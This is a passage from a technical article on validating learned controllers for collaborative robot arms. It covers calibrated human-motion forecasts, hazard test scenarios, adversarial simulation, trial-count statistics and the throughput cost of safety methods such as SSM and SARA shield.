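For example, a threshold of 4 and a predicted scale of 3 cm give a sphere with a radius of 12 cm. Thumm and colleagues set the permitted miss rate to 0.01%, so the formula needs at least 9,999 calibration examples. With fewer, the required rank would be higher than the number of scores.

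The network predicts the next 0.4 s from two seconds of camera images. The spheres replace the worst-case human set in SARA shield. On Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human motion, the sets compared as follows.

| Method | Joint positions missed | Forecasts with a miss | Median volume | 95th percentile volume | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, 2 m/s | 0.0005% | 0.29% | 0.69 m³ | 3.2 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
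| Conformal, threshold per joint and time | 0.016% | 1.3% | 0.09 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one threshold for the whole forecast | 0.0001% | 0.046% | 0.41 m³ | 6.4 m³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Network's own error estimate, uncalibrated | 0.68% | 18% | 0.01 m³ | 0.17 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

Calibration matters because the uncalibrated sets, though tiny, have a bound that allows a dangerous failure every 62 hours. The sets with a threshold per joint are 7.6 times smaller than the worst-case sets but miss 32 times as many positions. Each forecast contains 130 positions (13 joints at 10 times), so a miss rate of 0.016% per position still left 1.3% of forecasts with at least one miss.

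The single threshold produces smaller sets than the worst-case method in the median and has a lower failure bound, but in difficult moments its sets grow to twice the worst-case volume. A program could use whichever set is smaller, but that would combine the two methods' misses.

The failure bounds come from a test with easier conditions than work at a workbench. Thumm and colleagues removed all movements faster than 2 m/s because the worst-case method assumes that people never move faster than that. This is fair to both methods, but it excludes the lunges that make it dangerous to rely on forecasts. Their simulated person was also in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If the failure rate grows in proportion to that time, the bound would rise from 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for a worker who spends 30 minutes per hour there.

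Conformal prediction also requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new situation with any calibration example would not change the probabilities. A new task or an unusually quick worker can break this condition. Thumm and colleagues calibrated on one person's movements and tested on another's, and they list larger and more diverse data as future work.

They also run a detector for unfamiliar inputs. When it rejects a camera image, the program uses the pose it had forecast earlier instead. This kept the system running through more interruptions, but the detector removed only two of the 436 forecasts with a miss.

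In *SPARC* (2026), Hossain, Teusch and Müller propose an uncertainty score that needs only one run of the network. The 10% of cases with the highest scores had 1.79 times the average error. A policy could slow the robot when the score is high, but that difference is too small to identify the dangerous cases, and the authors claim no guarantee for this use.

Their prediction regions have a target coverage of 95%. If each of the 130 joint positions in a forecast had a 5% chance of falling outside its region, an average of 6.5 would fall outside per forecast. The coverage is also averaged over situations, so the regions can meet the target while missing most sudden reaches, as long as they are almost always right when the worker stands still.

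*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that conformal methods can calibrate a hazard detector to limit either false alarms or misses. A guarantee of at most 5% false alarms limits needless slowdowns, but the detector may still miss most hazards.

### Building the scenarios

A test starts from a list of hazards for the particular cell. Observing workers helps in making this list, because they don't always stand where the drawings show them. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) turns operators' positions over time into a heatmap and uses it to propose a size for the protective zone. People then review the proposed size in the risk assessment. The same heatmap could show which places the test scenarios need to cover.

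The list should also include workers' mistakes. In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) simulate mistakes by adding a step to the normal work sequence, leaving one out, replacing one, or swapping two neighbouring steps. At the workbench, skipping the step "wait for the arm to withdraw" creates a hazard that nobody would see by watching a careful worker.

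Each hazard then gets a trial and a matched control.

| Hazard | Hazard trial | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Same target | Worker reaches for the part the arm is about to pick | Worker reaches for a part off the arm's path |
| Lunge | A part falls and the worker grabs for it | A part falls and the worker lets it go |
| Clamping | Worker puts a hand where the gripper will come down | Worker puts a hand beside that spot |
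| Head contact | Worker leans in to inspect a part | Worker starts to lean in, then straightens up |
| Hidden hand | Hand passes behind the arm towards the part | Hand passes behind the arm and withdraws |

The start positions, the worker's speed, the timing and the sensor delay should vary from trial to trial. *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports results separately for delays of 0, 100 and 150 ms and for different obstacle speeds. This shows where a method starts to fail, which a single average would hide. Computing time adds to the delay. The forecasts of Thumm and colleagues took a median of 66 ms on a fast desktop computer, and a person moving at 1.6 m/s covers about 11 cm in that time.

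The baseline should be a second policy of the same kind, trained only on current positions so that it lacks the information to predict the hand's motion. Removing the hand's velocity from the inputs of a finished policy would be an unfair test, because the network has never seen such inputs and may behave erratically. It is also worth testing a third controller that assumes the hand will continue in a straight line at its present velocity, because a network that can't outperform it doesn't justify its added complexity.

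All the controllers need the same filter. At each control step, the program should log the action the policy proposed, the action the robot executed and whether the filter intervened. Without the proposed action, an engineer who sees the arm slow down can't tell whether the policy or the filter slowed it. In simulation, it also helps to repeat the trials with the filter calculating its interventions but not applying them, since an early intervention changes the rest of the trial.

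### Measures and a scored example

Six measures cover most of what an engineer needs to know:

- **Lead time** is the time between the policy's first change of motion and the moment when the arm would have reached the limit on its unchanged course.
- A **missed hazard** is a hazard trial in which the arm reaches the limit, or the filter intervenes, before the policy changes its motion.
- A **needless slowdown** is a control trial in which the arm is clearly slower than in the same task with nobody present.
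- **Minimum distance** is the smallest gap between the arm and the worker while the arm is moving.
- **Speed and energy at contact** apply to each contact, with the energy limit for that body part beside them.
- **Intervention rate** should also count early checks that change the policy's action.

Before the test, the engineer has to define what counts as a change of motion, for instance a drop of at least 20% in the proposed speed compared with the matched control. With a lower threshold, the engineer would mistake ordinary jitter in the network's output for anticipation.

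Minimum distance is misleading if it includes times when the arm is stationary. In a pilot study with a person restacking cubes, *SplatCtrl* (2026) compared an arm that steered around the person with one that stopped whenever the person entered its workspace. The stopping arm often stood idle close to the person, which reduced the separation, so it would look more dangerous if judged on minimum distance alone.

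Suppose the gripper is 1.5 m from the worker's hand and approaching at 0.4 m/s just as the hand starts towards the part the arm is about to pick. The hand's movement adds 0.6 m/s, so the gap closes at 1.0 m/s. The SSM formula allows the arm to move at 0.4 m/s until the distance falls to 0.84 m. If the arm continues unchanged, it reaches this limit after 0.66 s.

The policy acts every 0.2 s. At 0.4 s, with the hand 1.1 m away, it lowers its proposed speed to 0.2 m/s. In the matched control, with the hand at the same distance at the same time, it keeps to 0.4 m/s. At 0.8 s, the hand reaches the part and stops, and the arm turns to another tray. The smallest gap is about 0.78 m, where the formula allows 0.34 m/s. The proposed 0.2 m/s is below that limit, so the filter never intervenes. The baseline policy keeps proposing 0.4 m/s, and the filter has to slow it down from 0.66 s. The first policy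 slowed down 0.26 s before that, which is its lead time. The baseline trial counts as a missed hazard but not a violation.

Over 50 hazard trials and 50 controls, invented results might look like this. The third policy simply moves slowly all the time.

| Measure | Predicting policy | Baseline | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early changes in hazard trials | 41 | 6 | 0 |
| Missed hazards | 9 | 44 | 12 |
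| Needless slowdowns in controls | 7 | 5 | 50 |
| Intervention rate in hazard trials | 2% | 11% | 3% |
| Violations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Violations don't distinguish the three policies, and the intervention rate makes the slow policy look nearly as good as the predicting one. Only the early changes and needless slowdowns show the difference. The types of hazard missed also matter, because if seven of the nine are lunges, the policy has learned to anticipate ordinary reaching but not accidents.

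### Why replayed recordings mislead

Most published tests use recordings of people because they are cheap and repeatable. Parma and colleagues ran all their controllers against the same recording, so no controller could benefit from a more cautious person. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) recorded laser-scanner data and robot motion during the production of ten motors with workers present, then replayed the data to compare safety strategies. Replaying recordings is a sensible way to compare two filters on identical movements.

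A person replayed from a recording doesn't react to the robot, which is why people in Thumm and Althoff's simulations walked into the stopped arm. Replay also leaves out hazards that the robot causes. A real worker may flinch when the arm swings past, or reach faster to get to the part before the arm does.

Replayed recordings can also misrepresent how people wait. Thumm and colleagues describe an earlier handover simulator in which a recorded hand picks up an object, holds it out and then stays motionless. A policy can learn from this that an outstretched hand never moves. It would then do well in every replayed test but fail when an impatient worker moved their hand.

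Calibration doesn't solve this. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) explains that people adjust to what a robot does, so a new robot plan changes how they move, and prediction sets calibrated beforehand lose their guarantee. Its method simulates how people would respond to each new plan, then recalculates the sets. The result is still uncertain because simulated people may not respond as real ones do. The paper is about mobile robots in crowds, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a worker who shares a table with a robot arm all day.

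It is reasonable to screen policies on recordings first, then vary the scenarios with a simulated person who reacts, and finish with live trials. People should not lunge at a moving arm for a test, so a dummy hand on a motorised rail can reproduce the dangerous scenarios at full speed while people do the ordinary work with the filter on. If people's movements differ clearly from the recordings, the engineer should record them again with the new policy running and recalibrate any forecast that the cell relies on.

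Thumm and colleagues tested their forecasts with a person and a real Franka arm, and report that the arm stopped before the person could reach it in all tested instances. We can't calculate a failure rate from this result without the number of instances, which reports of live tests should include.

### Searching for dangerous behaviour

A list of test scenarios includes only those that somebody thought of. In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020), Huck, Ledermann and Kröger proposed using an optimisation algorithm to search for high-risk human behaviour in simulation. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), they gave a virtual worker 36 combinations of walking and leaning, and rewarded it for provoking collisions above the force limits. There are almost three trillion possible sequences of eight such actions, each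 lasting 1.6 seconds in total.

Their algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, tries sequences and spends more of its attempts on those that came close to a dangerous collision. They tested it on six simulated cells, each with a safety flaw that people outside the project had designed. One cell had a sensor mat that the worker could walk around. In another, the speed limit did not account for the weight of the workpiece. Over ten runs per cell, tree search missed the flaw once and random search missed it seven times. Tree search needed an average of 15 to 132 attempts, depending on the cell, and random search needed 29 to 203.

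The one time the search missed, it kept returning to a collision that was nearly severe enough. An engineer should therefore repeat the search from several random starts and fix each hazard before searching again.

The search over work sequences has a different strength, because it can find mistakes in the order of steps. In Huck and colleagues' example, a worker carries parts to a robot while a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away. Four possible actions in six positions give 4,096 sequences, but only 266 remain after ruling out impossible ones, such as those where the worker puts down a part before picking one up. The program first simulates the sequences closest to normal work, then takes the riskiest ones and varies the walking speed and where the worker puts the part.

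The guided search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences in 500 simulation runs, compared with 27 for random search. With 300 runs, both found 17, but those from the guided search were closer to normal work. The advantage is modest, and random search is a reasonable first step for anyone who doesn't want to build the guided version.

Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to search for failures in a robot's safety system. In *Falsification of Robot Safety Systems using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a master's thesis at Chalmers University with the robot maker ABB, Andersson and Kara trained an agent to collide with a large industrial robot despite its safety zones. The agent found collisions in one workstation but couldn't handle similar workstations without new tuning. Training with soft actor-critic was unstable and very sensitive to its settings. If such an agent finds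 no collisions, that is weak evidence of safety, because the training may not have worked.

*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) first searches an abstract formal model for event sequences that lead to an unsafe state and then uses simulation. One flaw planted for its tests was a delay between the worker entering the safety zone and the robot stopping. The delay causes a collision only if the worker approaches fast enough, so a test at normal walking pace could miss it.

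These searches need some changes before they can test a learned policy:

- **The target.** With a verified-stop filter and a virtual worker who keeps to the assumed speed, there may be no violations to find. The search should instead look for interventions and short lead times.
- **The arms.** The virtual worker in the six cells has no arm movements. The program only checks whether some arm posture could touch the robot, so a policy that watches the hands has nothing to respond to.
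- **The risk score.** The search over work sequences counts the risk as zero when the robot is slower than a threshold, typically 250 mm/s. It would overlook a sharp part that slowly clamps a hand.
- **Repeatability.** Both methods assume that the robot always responds to the same behaviour in the same way. A policy that still adds randomness to its actions doesn't, so the engineer should switch the randomness off or simulate each sequence several times.

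The virtual worker must also behave plausibly. If it is allowed to run straight at the arm, it will always trigger an intervention, and no policy could have anticipated the move. Huck and colleagues leave the final judgement about each finding to a person. They also stress that a search that finds no hazards doesn't prove there are none.

### How many trials are enough

If $n$ independent trials produce no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as

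$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, a clean record would have a probability below 5%. For larger tests, $3/n$ is a good approximation.

| Trials | Upper bound, no violations | Upper bound, one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Twenty trials without a violation, a typical number for a demonstration on a real arm, are compatible with a violation rate of one in seven. Even 500 such trials are compatible with a rate of 0.6%. If the worker reaches into the arm's path in one of every ten 10-second cycles, an eight-hour shift contains 288 such reaches, and a 0.6% rate would mean one or two violations per shift.

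The same calculation applies to missed hazards. Nine misses in 50 trials are 18%, but the upper bound is about 29%. Calculating the bound separately for each type of hazard is useful because if only ten of 500 clean trials involved lunges, they show only that the violation rate for lunges is below 26%.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose five workers do 100 trials each. If the results of one worker's trials have a correlation of 0.1, the 500 trials are equivalent to only $500/(1 + 99 \times 0.1) \approx 46$ independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.6% to 6.3%. The engineer can't estimate this correlation from a record with no failures, so has to assume a value. Recruiting more workers helps more than having the same ones do more trials.

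Thumm and colleagues made a similar correction, using a smaller effective number of forecasts because consecutive forecasts share 49 of their 50 input poses. To estimate how often a failed forecast leads to contact, they placed the failed forecasts at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot, and four placements led to a dangerous failure. The large number of placements makes the estimate precise for those particular failures but adds no new human movements, because every placement reuses one of a few hundred failed forecasts from a single test person.

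Comparing two controllers takes fewer trials if both face the same scenarios. The McNemar test uses only the scenarios where their outcomes differ. Suppose that in 100 scenarios, 12 produce a violation only with the baseline and three only with the predicting policy. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering* used this test to evaluate its predictive controller, which had 38.7% fewer collisions at the gripper than an SSM controller and 27.3% fewer than a CBF filter. Because it made several comparisons, it corrected for the greater chance that one of them would look significant by luck.

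These calculations should exclude trials from an adversarial search, because the algorithm chose them for being dangerous. Including them would make the violation rate look far higher than in normal work, or far lower once the engineer has fixed the problems they revealed. The calculations should also exclude scenarios that the engineer used to tune the policy. The final count should use a frozen policy and new scenarios, drawn in the proportions expected in the real cell.

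## Measuring the throughput that safety costs

The trials that check a policy for violations can also measure how much work the arm completes. To find how much a safety measure reduces throughput, the engineer needs to measure the same task with and without it. Running an arm without safety measures beside a person is dangerous, so that run has to take place with nobody in reach, or in simulation. Thumm and colleagues recorded their real arm moving beside a person and compared the recording with a simulated run of the same motion at full speed.

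### What to measure

Five measures cover most cells:

- **Cycles per hour** should include only finished cycles, with the part in the right place.
- **Relative efficiency** is the share of its planned motion that the arm completes, compared with the same arm running without safety measures for the same time. A policy that chooses its own path has no planned motion, so the engineer has to compare cycles instead.
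- **Stops and idle time** show how often the arm halts and how long it stands still.
- **Recovery time** runs from the moment the worker is out of the way until the arm is back at its planned speed.
- **The worker's pace** is the time the worker needs per part, both with the arm running and with it switched off.

*On the improvement of the combination of Power and Force Limiting* (Manzardo and Vidoni, 2025) compares two safety methods by cycle time, stops and idle time. Both methods let the arm keep moving as long as it can slow to a harmless contact speed before the person reaches it. The older method always allows time for the longest full stop, while the new one calculates how long the arm needs to slow down. A simulated arm completed five pick-and-place cycles while a point representing the person moved along a fixed loop.

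| Cycle without interference | Person's loop | Cycle time, older method | Cycle time, new method | Stops, older method | Stops, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3 s | 12.2 s | 10.0 s | 6 | 0 |
| 10 s | 6 s | 11.8 s | 10.8 s | 5 | 4 |
| 20 s | 3 s | 23.8 s | 23.4 s | 15 | 9 |
| 20 s | 6 s | 24.4 s | 24.2 s | 11 | 10 |

In the first row, the new method raises throughput from 295 to 360 cycles per hour. In the third row, it also prevents six stops but saves only 0.4 s per cycle, so a drop in stops does not reliably predict the gain in throughput. The slower arm stopped more often over the five cycles, probably because it spent longer in the person's way.

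Measuring idle time can also miss much of the loss. With the older method in the first row, five cycles took 61 s instead of 50. The arm stood still for 9.8% of the 61 s, or about 6 s. It probably lost the other 5 s braking and getting back up to speed.

Recovery time depends partly on how quickly the program confirms that the worker has gone. Svarny and colleagues' controller switched to a stricter mode immediately but waited for confirmation before switching back. This is sensible, but if confirmation takes 1 s and the arm stops 60 times an hour, the cell loses one minute per hour.

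The worker may also be the bottleneck. If the worker takes 10 s to assemble each part, the cell produces at most 360 assemblies per hour, and an arm that delivers 500 parts per hour only builds up a queue. If the arm's movements make the worker hesitate for 1 s per part, output drops to about 327 per hour, even though the arm's figures don't change.

Some methods make the permitted distance depend on the worker's attention. *PRO-MIND* (2024) adapted the arm's path to the worker's hands and let the arm come closer without stopping when the worker was aware of its motion. In tests with participants, it cut the arm's idle time almost to zero, significantly below that of two earlier methods. Attention can lapse, however, so such methods still need a limit that protects a distracted worker.

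### Why success rate is not throughput

Papers on learned controllers usually report the share of attempts that succeed. In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning within a Human-Robot Disassembly Environment*, Elguea-Aguinaco, Serrano-Muñoz and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to pull a peg out of a slot, away from the worker. On a real KUKA arm, it succeeded in 95% of attempts with the loosest-fitting parts and in about 85% with tighter ones. They argue that pulling away from the worker makes safety stops less likely. But they report neither the number of stops nor the time per extraction, so the results don't show whether the policy would raise output.

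To convert a success rate into throughput, the engineer needs the time per attempt $t$ and the extra time $r$ that it takes to clear up a failure, both in seconds. With success rate $p$, the number of successful cycles per hour is

$$N = \frac{3600\,p}{t + (1-p)\,r}.$$

A production manager can't choose between two policies on success rate alone. Suppose policy A takes 12 s per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, while policy B takes 8 s and succeeds 85% of the time. If failures need no clearing up, A completes 285 cycles per hour and B completes 383. If a worker needs a minute to retrieve a dropped part after each failure, A completes 228 and B completes 180.

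A worker can also lower output without triggering a stop. In simulations by Elguea-Aguinaco and colleagues, the best policy succeeded in 88% of attempts when the worker's hand was almost still and in 76% when it moved. In about 97% of the failures with a moving hand, the arm chose the correct side but did not get the peg out, which would not count as a safety violation. The researchers blame the reward, which kept switching between removing the peg and avoiding the hand.

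Even small delays should be measured, because their effect depends on the length of the cycle. Mulkana and colleagues say their energy filter occasionally lengthens the arm's approach, but call the effect minimal compared with the safety benefit. An extra 0.3 s would add only 0.5% to a one-minute cycle, but 5% to a 6 s cycle.

### Six safety methods on the same recordings

Thumm and colleagues compared the throughput of several safety methods on identical human movements. Six people each did five tasks for three minutes within the arm's workspace, which gave 30 recorded trials. They stacked blocks, built a tower, solved a puzzle, drove in screws and assembled robot modules. The arm stood still during the recordings. Thumm and colleagues then simulated how it would have moved between two positions at the outer edges of the shared table under each method:

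- A **fixed stop zone** halts the arm whenever any body part is within 1.17 m of its base.
- **Constant reduced speed** limits the arm to 0.25 m/s at all times.
- **Dynamic SSM** is the verified-stop shield, which stops the arm at the last safe moment.
- A **reduced-speed zone** allows full speed until a body part is within 0.73 m of the base, then 0.25 m/s.
- The **reflected mass** method scales the speed so that the energy of a possible contact stays below the limit for clamping.
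- **SARA shield** allows contact within energy limits and checks whether clamping is possible.

The table shows the mean relative efficiency with a blunt tool and the standard deviation across trials. The cycle counts are based on these percentages and a cell that would complete 600 cycles per hour without safety measures. The last column assumes that the worker is close to the arm only a fifth of the time.

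| Method | Relative efficiency | Cycles per hour, worker always close | Cycles per hour, worker close a fifth of the time | Provably safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stop zone | 6.8 ± 10.7% | 41 | 488 | Yes |
| Constant reduced speed | 38.5 ± 8.5% | 231 | 231 | No |
| Dynamic SSM | 59.2 ± 19.7% | 355 | 551 | Yes |
| Reduced-speed zone | 64.5 ± 13.8% | 387 | 557 | No |
| Reflected mass | 83.4 ± 3.4% | 500 | 500 | No |
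| SARA shield | 92.6 ± 6.3% | 556 | 591 | Yes |

"Provably safe" here means safe under the assumptions that Thumm and colleagues make about sensors, human speed and the arm's tracking. They exclude the two reduced-speed methods because a sharp tool can injure someone even at 0.25 m/s, and the reflected mass method because it assumes that the person stands still.

The recordings are close to a worst case for a fixed stop zone, because the person was constantly working inside the arm's workspace. In many factories, a worker comes to the table only occasionally. The last column assumes that the arm runs at full speed whenever the worker is away, except with the two methods that slow it regardless of distance. Under this assumption, the fixed stop zone rises from 41 to 488 cycles per hour, more than twice as many as constant reduced speed, and SARA shield's lead over dynamic SSM shrinks from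 201 cycles per hour to 40. An engineer should therefore measure how often the worker is close before choosing a more complicated method.

The conversion to cycles also assumes that the arm spends the whole cycle moving. If the gripper takes 2 s of a 6 s cycle to open and close, and the safety method slows only the other 4 s, dynamic SSM allows about 411 cycles per hour instead of 355.

Part of SARA shield's lead comes from its clamping check. When Thumm and colleagues switched this check off and treated every contact as clamping, efficiency fell to 82.3%, or 494 cycles per hour. With the check on, efficiency was almost the same for sharp tools (92.5%) and blunt ones (92.6%), because the person was usually free to move away.

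The efficiencies for the two zones are probably too high. The zones' distances match those that Svarny and colleagues calculated for a KUKA arm, but those are measured from the arm's moving parts. For zones measured from the base, Svarny and colleagues added the arm's reach of 0.8 m, so their arm slowed down at 2.13 m in one test and stopped at 1.97 m in another. Thumm and colleagues measured from the base without adding the reach. Larger zones would have lowered both efficiencies, and a 1.17 m zone probably would not protect a person when the arm is stretched towards them.

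The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The lowest reported p-value, $8 \times 10^{-12}$, requires 60 independent comparisons, but the blunt and sharp results come from the same 30 recordings from six people. If each person counts once, the smallest possible p-value is $1/2^6$, or about 1.6%. SARA shield is still very likely to be faster in tasks like these, since it outperformed the other methods in every trial except one against the reflected mass method. The size of the gain for other workers is less certain.

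On the real arm, with a person working beside it and the tool set to a sharp edge, SARA shield reached 93.7 ± 4.9% and dynamic SSM 55.9 ± 19.2%. When the arm passed the person while moving between the two positions, SARA shield hardly slowed it, while dynamic SSM stopped it or slowed it a lot. These results are close to the simulated ones, which suggests that working beside a moving arm did not change people's behaviour enough to affect the results. Thumm and colleagues don't state how many trials these averages cover.

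An earlier experiment on a real arm suggests the same. Svarny and colleagues timed 20 repetitions of a pick-and-place task under five sets of rules while a person regularly reached in to replace an object. The arm worked fastest when it slowed down near any body part and stopped only for the head. It was slower with zones around its base than with the two-stage rules based on distances between body parts and the arm.

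In all these tests the arm followed a preset pick-and-place path, so the percentages measure the safety method, not a learned policy. Under the same filter, a learned policy could do better if it avoids the worker, or worse if it keeps heading for the worker's hands.

### Laps, missed points and the risk of a single number

Parma and colleagues tested their two new controllers in a 15,000-second simulation. The first, which could swerve freely, finished the most laps but missed more than a third of the points it was supposed to pass through. The second, which also adjusted its pace, finished fewer laps but missed far fewer points.

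A pick-and-place lap is useful only if the gripper reaches both the part and its destination. The last column estimates the number of useful laps, assuming the controller misses each point independently and with equal probability.

| Controller | Laps | Points reached | Estimated useful laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional SSM | 41 | 100% | 41 |
| Free to swerve | 994 | 62.9% | 393 |
| Adjusts pace, limits swerving | 789 | 92.9% | 681 |

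On this estimate, the second controller does over 70% more useful work than the first. The assumption may overstate the useful work of both, because an evasive arm is most likely to miss the points nearest the worker, and the parts may well be there. Counting the parts each controller places would measure its useful work directly.

The conventional controller's average pace is hard to reconcile with its lap count. The first controller never slows its progress along the plan, so its 994 laps are roughly what full pace allows. The second averaged 81% of full pace and finished 79% as many laps as the first, so its two figures are consistent. The conventional controller averaged 15%, which should give about 149 laps, but it finished 41. Parma and colleagues don't explain the difference. The average may describe the pace that the SSM rule permitted, while the arm's actual progress was slower.

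The comparison also lacks a count of violations for each controller. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the extra output came from better control and how much from accepting smaller gaps.

### Which settings buy speed

The table uses the SSM formula to show how much each setting matters. It starts from the values Parma and colleagues use and changes one value at a time, with the worker 1.0 m away.

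| Setting | Allowed speed |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.56 m/s |
| Margin of 0.10 m instead of 0.25 m | 0.71 m/s |
| Margin of 0.40 m instead of 0.25 m | 0.41 m/s |
| Reaction time of 0.10 s instead of 0.15 s | 0.67 m/s |
| Reaction time of 0.30 s instead of 0.15 s | 0.27 m/s |
| Deceleration of 5 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s² | 0.91 m/s |
| Human speed of 2 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s | 0.43 m/s |

Each centimetre of margin lowers the allowed speed by about 1 cm/s, and each 10 ms of reaction time lowers it by about 2 cm/s. Shortening the reaction time by 50 ms therefore gains as much speed as shrinking the margin by 11 cm. Doubling the reaction time halves the speed, because the arm and the worker keep moving towards each other during the delay.

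These values describe the equipment and the worker, so an engineer can't safely make the robot faster just by entering more favorable ones. A smaller margin needs a more accurate sensor, and a shorter reaction time needs a faster camera, network or program. Harder braking needs a lighter load or stronger motors, and new measurements of the stopping time. No equipment upgrade justifies assuming that the worker moves more slowly.

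Reflected mass plays a similar role for contact. At a fixed energy limit, halving this mass raises the permitted speed by 41%. For example, under the 0.49 J limit for blunt contact with the hand, reducing the mass from 4.26 to 2.13 kg raises the permitted speed from 0.48 to 0.68 m/s.

Raising the speed limit saves time only in the part of the cycle when the limit slows the arm. If the SSM limit governs 1.5 s of a 6-second cycle, raising it by about a quarter, from 0.56 to 0.71 m/s, shortens that part to 1.2 s and increases throughput by only about 5%. Sharp and blunt tools gave nearly identical results for the same reason. A blunt tool permits much higher speeds when a hand could be clamped, but that was possible during only a small part of the cycle.

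### Choosing an operating point

Safety limits that protect the worker from injury come from the risk assessment, and the engineer should set them before looking at throughput. The engineer can then choose how cautiously the arm behaves within those limits. Settings that control this include the penalty on interventions, the distance at which the policy starts to slow down and the constant $\gamma$ in a control barrier function. Each combination of settings is a possible **operating point**.

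To compare the candidates, the engineer runs each one on the same scenarios and plots cycles per hour against a safety measure. When a verified filter is active, all candidates may have zero violations, so the violation count is a poor measure. Filter stops per hour, the smallest gap while the arm is moving, or contact energy as a share of its limit distinguishes the candidates better. The results below, for four penalty weights, are invented for illustration.

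| Penalty on interventions | Cycles per hour | Filter stops per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 410 | 38 |
| Low | 455 | 14 |
| Medium | 440 | 9 |
| High | 380 | 8 |

The policy without a penalty is not worth considering, because the low penalty gives more cycles and fewer stops. Each avoided stop saves time, so some caution increases output. The other three policies form the Pareto front, the set of options where improving one measure worsens the other. Going from low to medium loses 15 cycles per hour and avoids five stops. Going from medium to high loses another 60 cycles and avoids only one more stop, which is hard to justify. The choice between low and medium depends on whether frequent stops annoy the worker or wear out the brakes.

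Differences as small as 15 cycles may come from chance, so this comparison also needs several random seeds per setting and a final test on new scenarios.

An automatic search can find candidate settings faster. Parma and colleagues used the program Optuna to choose settings that kept the pace high while minimising tracking errors and safety violations. Such a search needs a rule for weighing these aims against each other, and that rule can hide a trade-off between safety and output, as a penalty weight does in training. Plotting the candidates tested makes the trade-off visible.

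A production line with a fixed pace also has to meet its target in bad hours. In the simulations of Thumm and colleagues, a trial one standard deviation below the mean would give 237 cycles per hour with dynamic SSM and 518 with SARA shield. A line that needs 300 cycles every hour could not rely on dynamic SSM under those conditions, even though dynamic SSM averages 355. The plot should therefore show the output of a poor hour, such as the worst in ten, beside the mean.

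### What a learned policy can add

How much a policy can gain by avoiding slowdowns depends on the filter. In the close work that Thumm and colleagues recorded, SARA shield let the arm complete 92.6% of its planned motion, so avoiding every slowdown would add at most 8% to the number of cycles. Under dynamic SSM, it could add up to 69%. (A policy that found a shorter path than the planned one could exceed both figures.) Improving the filter may therefore be an easier way to raise output than improving the policy.

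One way to avoid slowdowns is to take a different route. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, estimate how long each possible path would take once the safety rules have slowed the arm. For each stretch they calculate a time dilation factor

$$\lambda = \max\left(1,\ \frac{v}{v_{\max}}\right),$$

where $v$ is the planned speed towards the person and $v_{\max}$ is the SSM limit. The pair of points on the arm and the person with the highest ratio determines the result. The estimated time is the planned time multiplied by $\lambda$.

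Suppose the direct path takes the robot towards a worker 1.0 m away at a planned speed of 1.0 m/s, where the limit is 0.56 m/s. Then $\lambda$ is about 1.8, and a stretch planned for 1 s takes 1.8 s. A detour planned for 1.4 s that never approaches the worker has a $\lambda$ of 1, so it saves 0.4 s although it is longer. An ordinary shortest-path planner would choose the direct path.

Tonola and colleagues' planner recalculates the path at least five times a second, and they report efficiency gains of up to 60% over standard approaches. It contains no learned policy, so a learned policy has to outperform planners like this one. They also object that learned planners often perform poorly in surroundings unlike those they were trained in. But their planner chooses paths based on where the person is now, while a policy that has learned the timing of the job could choose the detour before the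 worker's hand moves.

The other way is to change the order of the work. In *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation*, Liu, de Winter and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that decides which block an arm should pick next while a person picks blocks from the same table. The policy receives a 10 × 10 grid showing the remaining blocks and the person's arms. It outputs a position on the table, and the arm picks the block nearest that position. A conventional motion planner moves the arm and replans only when a person's arm blocks the current path. The reward favours finished picks and subtracts points for blocked targets and for every new path the planner has to find.

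Liu and colleagues compared this policy with three other ways of choosing the next block: at random, in a fixed order, and by a simple rule that takes any free block. All four used the same motion planner, and each completed the task 20 times. The learned policy had the fewest blocked targets and replanning requests. It kept its advantage when the simulated arms moved at random over the whole table instead of staying around one area.

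This is the closest published comparison to the one a cell designer needs, because only the choice of block differed. But Liu and colleagues measured blocked targets and replanning requests instead of cycle time, and a policy could reduce both by choosing distant blocks that take longer to fetch. The layer below the policy was also a replanner, not an SSM or contact filter, so the results don't show how many slowdowns the policy would have avoided with either of those. The published results for Human-Robot Gym, the simulator with SARA shield built in, don't give cycles per hour either.

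An engineer can run the missing comparison in the cell's own simulator, testing the learned policy against a conventional planner that reroutes around the worker and a simple rule that picks whatever part is free. All three need the same filter and settings, the same parts, and the same simulated workers, some of whom react to the arm. The simple rule is worth including because it takes an afternoon to write and needs no training. If the learned policy completes only 2% more cycles than the rule, the gain may not justify retraining and revalidating the policy every time the task changes.

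## Getting approval for a cell with a learned controller

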